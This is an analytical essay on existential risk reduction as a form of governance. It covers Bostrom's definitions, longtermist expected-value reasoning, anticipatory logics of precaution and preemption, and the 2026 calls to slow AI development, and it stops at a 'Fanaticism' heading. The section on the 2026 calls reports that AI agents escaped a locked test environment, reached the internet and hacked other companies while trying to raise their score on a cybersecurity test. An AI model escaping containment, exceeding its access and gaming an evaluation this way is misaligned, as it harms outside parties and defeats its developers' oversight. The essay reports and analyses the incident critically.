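# Existential risk reduction as a way of governing, and how it frames the future

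## What is existential risk reduction, and where did it come from?

Existential risk reduction is the effort to lower the chance that humanity dies out, or survives but permanently loses most of its potential. Philosophers, natural scientists, charitable funders, civil servants and the staff of artificial intelligence (AI) companies take part in it. The dangers they study include asteroids, engineered viruses, nuclear war and machines more intelligent than people. These dangers have little in common physically, but they are grouped together because each might, on some accounts, cause a loss that no later generation could repair.

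### The definition and its four classes

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, because people can recover from it or cope. Bostrom used the term "existential risks" for those that are both global and terminal, where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

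Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept this core idea and extended its scale over time, so that an existential risk is one that threatens all, or almost all, future generations. He distinguished four classes of existential risk, each defined in relation to "technological maturity", his term for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

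1. Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
2. Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there. Civilisation might collapse and not recover, collapse and rebuild in cycles, or level off, perhaps because a stable world regime blocks further invention.
3. Flawed realisation: humanity gets there in a way that yields only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can put this right. Machines without consciousness might replace people, for instance, and leave a rich civilisation with no one in it to enjoy the wealth.
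4. Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there in good order, and later events destroy its prospects. A hostile encounter with extraterrestrials would be a case.

Extinction is therefore only one way for an existential catastrophe to happen, and the end of the biological species may not be enough to count as one. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, so successors could replace the species without catastrophe if they carried on what was worth having. An existential catastrophe can also occur while the species survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of an AI that takes all control from people but conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as people conserve giant pandas.

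The definition also contains a judgement about what is good. Bostrom accepts this for flawed realisation and subsequent ruination, which nobody can identify without a view of what is valuable, but holds that extinction and stagnation can be identified by description alone. That claim seems too strong for stagnation. If a contented civilisation stayed forever slightly above today's level of technology, the definition would count this as an existential catastrophe, but many people would need to be persuaded that anything terrible had happened.

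Finally, "risk" depends on what people know. Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test as the first human-made existential risk, because some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but nobody could be sure at the time, and people have to act on the uncertainty they face.

A global catastrophic risk is a looser notion than an existential risk. It threatens very great harm on a world scale, but recovery may be possible. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field by two of its researchers, SJ Beard and Emile Torres (2024), cites several competing definitions. One sets the threshold at the death of about a tenth of the world's population, or comparable damage. A pandemic on that scale would be a global catastrophe, but it would become an existential one only if it started a collapse from which humanity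 never recovered.

### From a definition to a priority

To judge how much existential risk matters, the field relies on a few ideas beyond the definition. The first is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, one rescue plan might be certain to save 50 people, while another has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The second plan has the higher expected value, 100 lives, even though it will fail nine times in ten.

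Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines its strong form as the view that long-term effects are the most important feature of the most important decisions people make today. A strong longtermist judging a treaty on the settlement of space would look mainly at its consequences over thousands or millions of years, and much less at what the signatories would gain this decade.

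Bostrom's own, narrower rule, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A donor who followed it would prefer a programme that cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 9 per cent over one that made the survivors richer but left that chance unchanged. Bostrom offers maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and says that there are other moral ends. He also separates it from the better-known maximin rule, under which people pick the action with the best worst case. Some risk of annihilation always remains, since a collapse of the vacuum could already be on its way from a distant galaxy. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever anyone does, and a follower of maximin might as well just enjoy the present.

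Following maxipok can mean choosing the option with the lower expected value, as a thought experiment in *Beyond Existential Risk* shows. Terrorists have acquired weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1 per cent. A strong world government would reduce that risk to zero, but would also lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If a good future has a value of 100, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the world government and 1 × 95 = 95 with it. A follower of maxipok would set up the government anyway. The figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, the expected value would be 90 without the government and 95 with it.

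Maxipok would be safe to use if the only likely futures were very good or nearly worthless. Bostrom has suggested something close to this, reasoning that any civilisation that starts out good enough might drift towards the best one available. The article argues in reply that a permanent dictator could fix society at any point between these extremes, and might learn what is morally right and not care. If so, a person who considers only catastrophes will miss a great deal that remains to be decided even when catastrophe is avoided.

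Existential risk reduction aims at a state called existential security, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes as a place of safety where existential risk is low and stays low. Aird (2020) explains in *What is existential security?* that the risk must stay low because even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe close to certain if it never falls. At a constant risk of one in a thousand per year, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. Security does not require zero risk in any given year if the risk keeps shrinking. For example, if the risk is 1 per cent this century and halves in every century after, the total over all time stays below 2 per cent.

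### From the hydrogen bomb to the front page

People have told stories about the end of the world since they began to write, but in most of them somebody survives, there is an afterlife, or the world begins again. Beard and Torres argue that the idea of extinction as natural and final is recent. Biologists first had to accept that species can die out, and then that humans are one species among others. Scientists also agreed on hardly any mechanism that could cause human extinction until the second half of the twentieth century.

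In 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested their first thermonuclear weapons, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of the danger, to two minutes before midnight. Two years later, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. Manhattan Project scientists had founded the *Bulletin*, so people who had built nuclear weapons were already among those raising the alarm. There were already proposals for political remedies too, and Einstein wanted a supranational organisation to have sole authority over such weapons.

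The scientists were mostly concerned with particular weapons and the people those weapons would kill. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit shifted the focus to extinction itself, claiming that going from a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity to one that kills everybody is far worse than going from peace to the war that kills 99 per cent. Bostrom's 2002 paper then grouped separate dangers together as existential risks, a subject on which he complained that scholars had written less than on the dung fly. The paper roughly ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly end, placing "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which people might be living.

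Bostrom then founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012. The Oxford institute closed on 16 April 2024, and Sandberg (2024) called its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an epitaph. In its closing notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, the institute blamed growing administrative trouble with the philosophy faculty, which froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and let the remaining contracts lapse.

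By then the subject no longer depended on the researchers in one Oxford building. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) had introduced it to general readers. The book estimates the probability of each danger and argues that safeguarding humanity's future is the defining challenge of our time. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Heads of the leading AI companies and many academic researchers signed it.

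The subject returned to the front pages in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He put the chance at about 10 per cent. According to a column in *The Irish Times*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly agreed with him, and the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* ran headlines about human extinction. The columnist, who had met members of this movement a decade earlier, was unpersuaded. He thought that talk of apocalypse helps the industry raise money, because investors will assume that a product powerful enough to end the world can also make them rich. This possible motive is a reason to watch who profits from a warning, but it does not bear on whether the warning is correct. It also fits badly with Coxon's decision to resign in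 order to give his.

### A field without one doctrine

Beard and Torres describe this history as three successive paradigms, each with its own definitions, values and methods, rather than as the spread of Bostrom's philosophy.

The earliest approach to existential risk reduction grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and a utilitarianism that seeks the greatest total well-being. Bostrom's original four categories of risk, published in 2002, show the transhumanist influence. Two describe ways a "posthuman" civilisation might turn out badly, and a third is the failure to become posthuman at all. By 2013, "technological maturity" had replaced posthumanity in this role. This approach sorted dangers by their main cause, traced how each cause could lead to disaster, and looked for a point at which to interrupt the process. Beard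 and Torres think this works only where the paths to disaster are few and simple. They add that most people do not share the goals of filling space with posthumans and maximising value, and will find a field built on those goals absurd.

Around 2009 effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time, began to supply new people, new funds and a second paradigm that did not depend on transhumanism. Effective altruists compared causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, and they assigned probabilities to unprecedented events by treating probability as a degree of belief. In 2015 Ord and his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt redefined an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value. A minority in the movement wanted to prioritize preventing futures that contain suffering on an astronomical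 scale, some of which would count as "OK outcomes" under maxipok if humanity also reached maturity and flourished in great numbers.

The most recent paradigm took shape when people from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy entered the field. They pay less attention to individual hazards and more to the vulnerability of what those hazards strike. A supervolcano, for example, is a hazard that can block sunlight, and a society that depends on a few harvests is vulnerable to that loss. On this approach, a modest shock could destroy an already fragile civilisation. The lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann complained that her colleagues preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline, to "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion and freshwater scarcity. She also rejected the idea that extinction is bad mainly because it would prevent future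 people from existing. For her, what matters is the harm to those alive when it happens. If one accepts that, there is little difference between an existential catastrophe and a merely global one.

Beard and Torres note that individual scholars have moved between paradigms, and they do not claim that each paradigm replaced the one before it. Their account stops in 2020. They also have a stake in it, since they include Torres's own work on people who might want to destroy the world among the newer contributions. Even so, the disagreements they record about definition and value are real, and an objection to total utilitarianism or to space settlement may not apply to much of the field.

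### Studying it as a way of governing

Whether an asteroid will strike is a question of fact, but people choose to put asteroids, viruses and software on one list, rank that list above others and ask somebody to act on it. Those choices direct what people do with money, laws and their working lives. Political theorists who follow the French philosopher Michel Foucault use "governing" in this wide sense, for any organised attempt to steer conduct, whether by a state, a company or a charitable fund. Studying existential risk reduction this way means asking what it draws attention to, who acts, by what means and on whose behalf. Whether its claims are true is a separate question, since a sound warning might give power to the wrong people and a groundless one might fund a useful store of vaccines.

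Bostrom wrote that, from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, even the worst wars and plagues so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He called them tragic for those affected, and insisted that a risk is not acceptable just because it is endurable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that he sets the bar for existential risk needlessly high and so ranks violence on a planetary scale lower. The ranking has practical consequences. In 2013 Bostrom listed research on global catastrophes with little existential risk among the ways money for the field might be misspent.

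The same paper argues that institutions should reduce existential risk by anticipating dangers and getting their precautions right the first time, because extinction leaves no chance to learn from failure. It accepts that some future dangers might require every state to monitor each significant group or individual on its territory. It also warns that people could use speculative threats to justify aggression or an oppressive security bureaucracy, and that imperfect institutions that attempt such foresight could easily increase the risk.

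Most of the people who would benefit from existential risk reduction do not exist yet. Bostrom observes that even a world government would capture only a small part of the benefit for people now alive. The quadrillions who might live later would pay enormous sums for a little more safety today, if there were any way to trade with them. He presents this in economic terms, as a public good that markets undersupply. It is also a problem of representation, because whoever acts for these people must decide what they would want without being able to ask them.

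## How can a catastrophe that has never happened justify action now?

People usually defend a precaution by pointing to the past. A town builds a flood wall because the river has flooded before, and its engineers can estimate how often it will flood again. Nobody can defend work on existential risk in quite this way, because no existential catastrophe has ever happened. The reason for acting has to come from a future event that may never occur.

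Governments already justify action by pointing to events that have not happened. Anderson (2010), in *Preemption, precaution, preparedness*, pointed out that western states had waged war in Iraq and Afghanistan to forestall terrorism, culled birds abroad to prepare for avian flu, and set up carbon markets to limit climate change. Anderson, a geographer, calls this anticipatory action, in which a possible future both causes and justifies what people do now. He did not write about extinction, but his terms fit existential risk reduction closely. A "style" is an idea of what kind of thing the future is, a "practice" is a way people make particular futures present to themselves, and a "logic" is the reasoning by which they then intervene.

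### Making the future present

People once dealt with an uncertain future by using good judgement, and later also probability, which infers future events from how often they happened in the past. Anderson describes a newer style, "premediation", in which people treat the future as a surprise. Because it may differ radically from the past, they list many possible futures, including improbable ones, and stay ready to add more, rather than trying to predict what will happen or calculate its odds from past events. Bostrom's 2002 list of ways in which intelligent life might end is a clear example. Existential risk researchers still use probability where they can, as with asteroids, whose past impacts scientists can count.

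A list of possible futures doesn't move people to act, so they also need practices that let them count, picture or feel a future. Anderson's example of calculation is a catastrophe model from the firm Risk Management Solutions. It generates about 2,000 possible pandemics, which vary in how infectious and deadly the virus is, where it breaks out and what countermeasures people take, and estimates losses across all of them. His example of imagination is a British government study of infrastructure after climate change. It has four scenarios, each with an artist's impression, an invented history from 2005 to 2055 and short stories about the inhabitants. His example of performance is Dark Winter, a two-day exercise in the United States in June 2001. Twelve former senior officials played the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox outbreak that spread from shopping malls in three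 cities, and real journalists took part in a mock press conference. Testimony in Congress later described the players' horror at how unprepared the country was.

Existential risk researchers use all of these practices. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are an example of calculation, and stories about how an AI might seize power are an example of imagination. In *From distant catastrophe to present action*, Bland, Sundaram and Avin propose exercises that bring distant futures into the present, because they think abstract, faraway dangers paralyse people. An essay in Prospect describes a similar difficulty, drawing on the philosopher Günther Anders, who argued after Hiroshima that people could produce far more than they could imagine. According to the essay, the public hears about AI catastrophe in terms of probabilities and alignment failures, while cured diseases and abundance are easy to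 picture.

But vividness is a poor guide to likelihood. Dark Winter caused real alarm about a scenario its designers had written, and other designers could have caused as much alarm about something else. Bland and colleagues report the related criticism that existential risk studies dwell on a few futures that elites favour.

### Precaution, preemption and preparedness

Anderson distinguishes his three logics largely by when people act. Precaution means halting or limiting a process already identified as a threat, before the damage becomes irreversible and before scientists have settled how bad it will be. The idea entered European environmental law in the 1970s, and its central question is whether the response is proportionate to the threat. Anderson's examples include cuts in carbon emissions and moratoriums on new technologies. The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in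 training the most powerful AI systems follows the same logic.

Preemption means acting before a definite threat has formed. The 2002 US National Security Strategy committed the country to act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed", and the invasion of Iraq followed. People who preempt start a new process and accept whatever else it sets off. The war produced new security threats and new markets for private security firms. Anderson's other examples include scientists who create new viruses as part of disease control.

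Anthropic justifies its own work in a similar way. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic therefore builds the technology it warns about, hoping to show competitors that a company can be careful and still succeed. Schemes to watch everyone who might engineer a deadly virus would also be preemptive.

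Preparedness means accepting that the event may happen and limiting its consequences. After a 2004 law on civil emergencies, British authorities planned rest centres and emergency medical centres, and businesses kept backup communications in anonymous industrial units. Existential risk reduction takes a similar approach with work on refuges and on foods that people could produce after a volcanic eruption blocked the sun.

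Extinction creates problems for each of these logics. Precaution is normally limited by a test of proportionality, but that test does little to limit it here because almost any measure looks proportionate to the loss of everyone. Precaution also requires people to act before a point of no return, and nobody knows where that point lies for an AI that helps to build its successors. Preemption is tolerable when people can deal with the side effects later, but a company that builds a dangerous system before someone worse does might itself cause the catastrophe. Preparedness can help only before extinction, for instance by feeding the survivors of a nuclear war so that a global catastrophe does not become an existential one.

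People cannot learn to prevent extinction by studying past cases. Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, but, as Bostrom stressed, nobody will learn anything from extinction. People also learn little from apparent success. Suppose governments hold back a powerful AI model for two years and nothing terrible happens. Supporters of the delay will say that it worked, and opponents will say that there was never any danger. Both explanations fit the evidence, so a government could waste money on false alarms for decades, or abolish the one programme that was preventing a catastrophe, without knowing which it had done.

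### How likely must a catastrophe be?

If nobody can wait for proof, people need another standard for deciding which possibilities deserve attention. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) proposes that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher and former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

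Price starts from the idea that the burden of proof depends on which error does more harm. Emergency room doctors admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home one who is would be much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. He infers that anyone who wants to set aside a warning of extinction carries a far heavier burden of proof than those who want to take it seriously.

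His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the elastic seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned that the seals might fail in the cold. Thiokol at first recommended a delay, but after NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

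Price suggests commercial aviation as a benchmark for a technology that might kill everyone. With roughly 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is about one in ten million per flight, which he treats as a very crude upper limit on the risk people could accept from AI. One objection is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that people who cannot avoid a choice have to work with rough expert judgement. Another is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone alleges a disaster so vast that even a tiny probability of it seems to prohibit almost anything. Price grants that this worry is reasonable but says it does not apply to AI, because the probabilities people give for disaster are far from tiny.

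This makes a strong case for investigating, since an investigation requires few resources and many leading AI scientists share the concern. The aviation figure is harder to use. Airlines know their accident rate because they have flown hundreds of millions of times, and it is unclear whether the AI equivalent of one flight would be a model, a year or a company. No developer could demonstrate a risk of one in ten million for something nobody has built before. Making that standard a condition of permission would therefore amount to a ban, which needs a stronger justification than an investigation does.

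### When "if" turns into "then"

A low bar for taking possibilities seriously can also admit some that deserve no attention. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007), a philosopher of science, argues that ethicists have admitted far too many in discussing nanotechnology and plans to enhance human beings. He noticed that people often start a sentence with a possibility and end it with a demand. For example, they say that if engineers could connect brains directly to machines, people's private thoughts need protection. The demand treats something merely possible as if it were already on its way.

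His clearest example concerns immortality. If doctors were ever able to stop people ageing, it would be fair to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. The shortened version of this argument accuses anyone who questions the research today of complicity in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

Extrapolation often makes it easier to drop the "if" from a claim about the future and treat a possibility as an expectation. Nordmann cites the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, and the record included a projection that at this rate of improvement they might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentration to transmitting thoughts.

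He regards ethical concern as a scarce resource, and thinks that people who devote it to incredible futures have less for developments already under way. He sees the response to global warming as a better model. The public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

Nordmann also accuses Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that anyone who imagines the world of 2050 without human-level AI is making "a big assumption", and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann compares this to creationists who demand equal standing because biologists cannot prove evolution absolutely. The comparison is unfair, since Bostrom only asked readers to consider a possibility, while creationists want schools to teach their view. Bostrom's claim also looks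 stronger now that AI companies say they may be close to automating their own research. Waiting for certainty is also risky. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, whom Price quotes, say that decisions made now may heavily constrain the ones people face later.

Nordmann's test is still useful for judging any warning. A reader can check whether the speaker still treats the "if" as uncertain when demanding action, and whether the speaker has offered present-day evidence for it.

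### Boring apocalypses

Some of what would make a catastrophe possible already exists, and people can examine it without forecasting anything. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a formula from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The field's most recent paradigm analyses risk in terms of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. A hazard is an external threat, vulnerability is a weakness that allows it to cause harm, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. A major earthquake, for example, is a risk only if it could bring down buildings or institutions that stand in an earthquake zone. People can't prevent the earthquake, but they can strengthen the buildings or put them elsewhere. The framework has exceptions, since sturdy institutions would not help if a physics experiment made this region of space uninhabitable.

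Liu and colleagues criticise the field for looking mainly for hazards that could end humanity in a single event. Past civilisations often declined slowly, through weaknesses that made one another worse. Liu and colleagues call such endings "boring apocalypses". For example, a volcanic eruption could dim the sun for two years in a world that relies on a few staple crops and has developed no substitutes. Governments that distrust one another might then stop exporting grain, and two of them might go to war over what is left. None of these events would count as an existential hazard on its own.

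Some vulnerabilities exist because nobody has acted, such as the lack of substitute foods. Others are by-products of what people have built, such as centralised electricity grids that a solar flare could knock out. Governments maintain a few on purpose. The United States, for example, keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack so that its threat is believable, even though warning systems can err.

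AI can add to these weaknesses long before anyone builds a superintelligence. An AI surveillance system that could catch someone engineering a virus could also serve a totalitarian state, or destabilize deterrence by revealing where nuclear weapons are hidden. Liu and colleagues worry that a government might fund technical research on AI safety, assume the problem is solved and leave these weaknesses unaddressed.

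The historical evidence supports only part of this argument. Humanity survived the collapse of past civilisations, so history shows that slow collapse happens but doesn't show that it leads to extinction. The list of vulnerabilities is also very broad, including diets, birth rates and distrust of officials. If almost any social problem can contribute to existential risk, it is hard to decide which to address first. But the approach is less open to Nordmann's objection than most forecasts are, because launch-on-warning and the dependence on a few crops already exist.

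### The calls to slow AI in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced the text, which moves from forecast to demand in five steps:

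1. The leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
2. Nobody can say how much this would speed up progress, but AI might advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it.
3. Society may therefore need the option to buy time.
4. Competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.
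5. The American government should therefore support an international effort to develop those tools.

The argument remains conditional to the end. As The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026), the signatories do not call for a pause. They want people to be able to slow AI down if necessary, and Price's low bar is enough to support that. The fourth step matters most for what follows. Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they slowed down together.

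In September Amodei went further and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* (2026) lists his two reasons: AI is becoming better at developing AI, and the July incident showed agents acting against their developers' intentions. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that their governments then seek cooperation with authoritarian states. Developers would use the time gained to align, test and understand their models.

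His plan combines all of Anderson's logics. Slowing down is precaution. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already given a preparedness argument for it, that society might need time "to harden" against new capabilities. Anthropic would keep building in the meantime, which is preemption.

The move from "may need the option" to "must" depends heavily on how one interprets the July incident. It shows that a leading developer failed to contain its own agents, which is the sort of present evidence Nordmann asked for, but it does not show that people are about to lose control of AI for good. In a letter released by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called such behaviour a "warning shot" and said that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. One incident is not enough to support that conclusion. Alberto, in *The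 AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), observes that the summer's hacks might reflect either an uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence, and considers the difference irrelevant to his argument. But the difference affects which remedy is needed, because a negligent company could fix its security without anyone slowing research across the industry.

All such appeals assume that people can change the risk, since a warning about a fixed probability would give nobody a reason to act. Amodei (2026) makes this assumption explicit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that the risk from AI depends on how people build and govern it and rejecting the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. A figure such as Jacob Coxon's 10 per cent can therefore change once people have heard it and responded.

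The forecast does not establish who should carry out the slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. President Trump rejected the slowdown, and Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

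### The same argument in reverse

The investor Marc Andreessen also uses a possible future to argue for a present duty, but his is a duty to develop AI faster. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives", he wrote in a manifesto that Prospect quotes. The argument is that AI could cure diseases, so slowing it down would delay the cures, and people who might have lived would die. These deaths are as hypothetical as extinction. The reasoning resembles Nordmann's example of immortality, in which doubting the research becomes a kind of killing.

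Amodei accepts much of the premise. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But Andreessen leaves out the conditions his claim depends on. "Any deceleration" covers a six-week delay to fix a security flaw as well as a ten-year ban, and "will" assumes that faster AI brings the cures and no disaster that outweighs them. Medical researchers could also keep using existing models during a slowdown in developing new ones.

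A more careful version of the argument would still be a problem for Price. His low bar for acting is easy to accept when a false alarm does little harm, as in an emergency room where a healthy patient loses an evening. But if Amodei is right about the cures, a false alarm that delayed them by a year would kill people. Slowing AI would then be more like a criminal trial, where a wrong verdict ruins someone's life. The writer in Prospect warns against visions of the future so magnificent that living people come to seem expendable. The warning is aimed at the accelerationists, but it could also apply to those who would make dying patients wait for a cure for the sake of generations not yet born.

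A delayed cure would come too late for some people but would still help others, whereas extinction would leave nobody to cure. This difference favours caution, but how much delay it justifies depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much of that risk a slowdown would remove.

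## Why do tiny changes in probability outweigh large present benefits in this reasoning?

Bostrom thinks a slowdown that reduced the risk from AI only slightly can justify making patients wait for a cure. If the future is large enough, a change in humanity's chances far too small for anyone to notice can have a higher expected value than saving a billion people for certain. His reasoning needs four premises.

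1. The future may contain an enormous number of good lives.
2. Those lives count as much as lives today, and value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
3. People alive now can change the chance that those lives occur.
4. When outcomes are uncertain, the better act is the one with the higher expected value.

Parfit thought extinction would be far worse than near-extinction because it would prevent all the lives still to come. He wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation's whole possible history were a day, its history so far would take up a fraction of a second.

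### Bostrom's two figures

For his cautious estimate, Bostrom supposes that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for a billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He then imagines cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million (10⁻⁸).

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

The cut in risk is therefore worth a hundred million lives, but this result depends heavily on counting later lives equally. If someone instead counts a benefit for 1 per cent less with each year of delay (a pure time preference of 1 per cent a year), the billion years count for only about a hundred years and the 10¹⁶ lives for about a billion. The same cut in risk is then worth ten lives.

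Bostrom's second figure also counts minds that run on computers. He estimates that the stars within reach could power at least 10⁵⁴ years of conscious experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and considers cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰.

10⁵² lives × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

This doesn't match the result Bostrom states. He writes that the cut is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰, but his inputs give an answer ten billion times larger. The inputs also seem to contain a mistake. He equates the 10⁵⁴ years with 10⁷¹ computing operations, but at the 10¹⁷ operations a second he assumes for a human brain, that many operations would last 10⁵⁴ seconds.

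Neither slip affects Bostrom's conclusion, since any of these numbers is vastly larger than the population of the Earth. But it is a little worrying that the calculation can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without changing the conclusion, because this means its exact inputs do little to guide the decision. Bostrom himself notes that extremely small chances and infinite values raise problems that philosophers have not solved.

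### Strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) used this reasoning to compare what money can buy. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as everything more than about a hundred years from now.

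The near-future benchmark in this reasoning is insecticide-treated bednets, which prevent malaria and save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. To beat that, an act needs effects that don't fade. "Persistent states" matter here because they last a very long time once the world enters them. Extinction is one, and so is the rule of a superintelligent AI that can copy itself and never dies. If an act this decade changes which of these states the world ends up in, its effects could last as long as civilisation does.

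Greaves and MacAskill then estimate how many lives are still to come. Optimistic possibilities affect this estimate much more than pessimistic ones. A 50 per cent chance of no future lives only halves the expected number. But if someone who expects ten billion lives a century for a million years gives a 1 per cent chance to a trillion a century for a hundred million years, the expected number rises a hundredfold. They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴ lives, but they also use 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴, the last on the assumption that nobody settles space or creates digital minds.

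| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening healthcare against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety research and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" assumes a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below the 1 to 10 per cent that experts tend to give. It also assumes that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 per cent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Each $1 billion would then lower the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, so each $100 would lower it by 10⁻¹². With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, that $100 would save an expected 100 lives.

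On the most cautious estimate of the future, only work on AI safety does more good than bednets, although work on pandemics comes close. But the evidence for AI safety is also the weakest. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much safety work achieves, and the 1 per cent is their own guess. Even if they overestimated the benefit by a factor of 4,000, AI safety would still equal bednets. They also acknowledge that even a modest pure time preference would defeat the argument. Most moral philosophers reject any such preference, but in one survey of economists who specialise in discounting, only 38 per cent agreed that the rate should be zero.

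The argument so far concerns which acts are better, but many people deny that they must always do what is best. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal is at stake, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and the act violates no serious moral constraint. They think donating to pandemic prevention meets these conditions. They deny that the same reasoning would excuse atrocities, because constraints against those are close to absolute and there is nearly always another way to achieve the goal. They point out that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

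### Fanaticism

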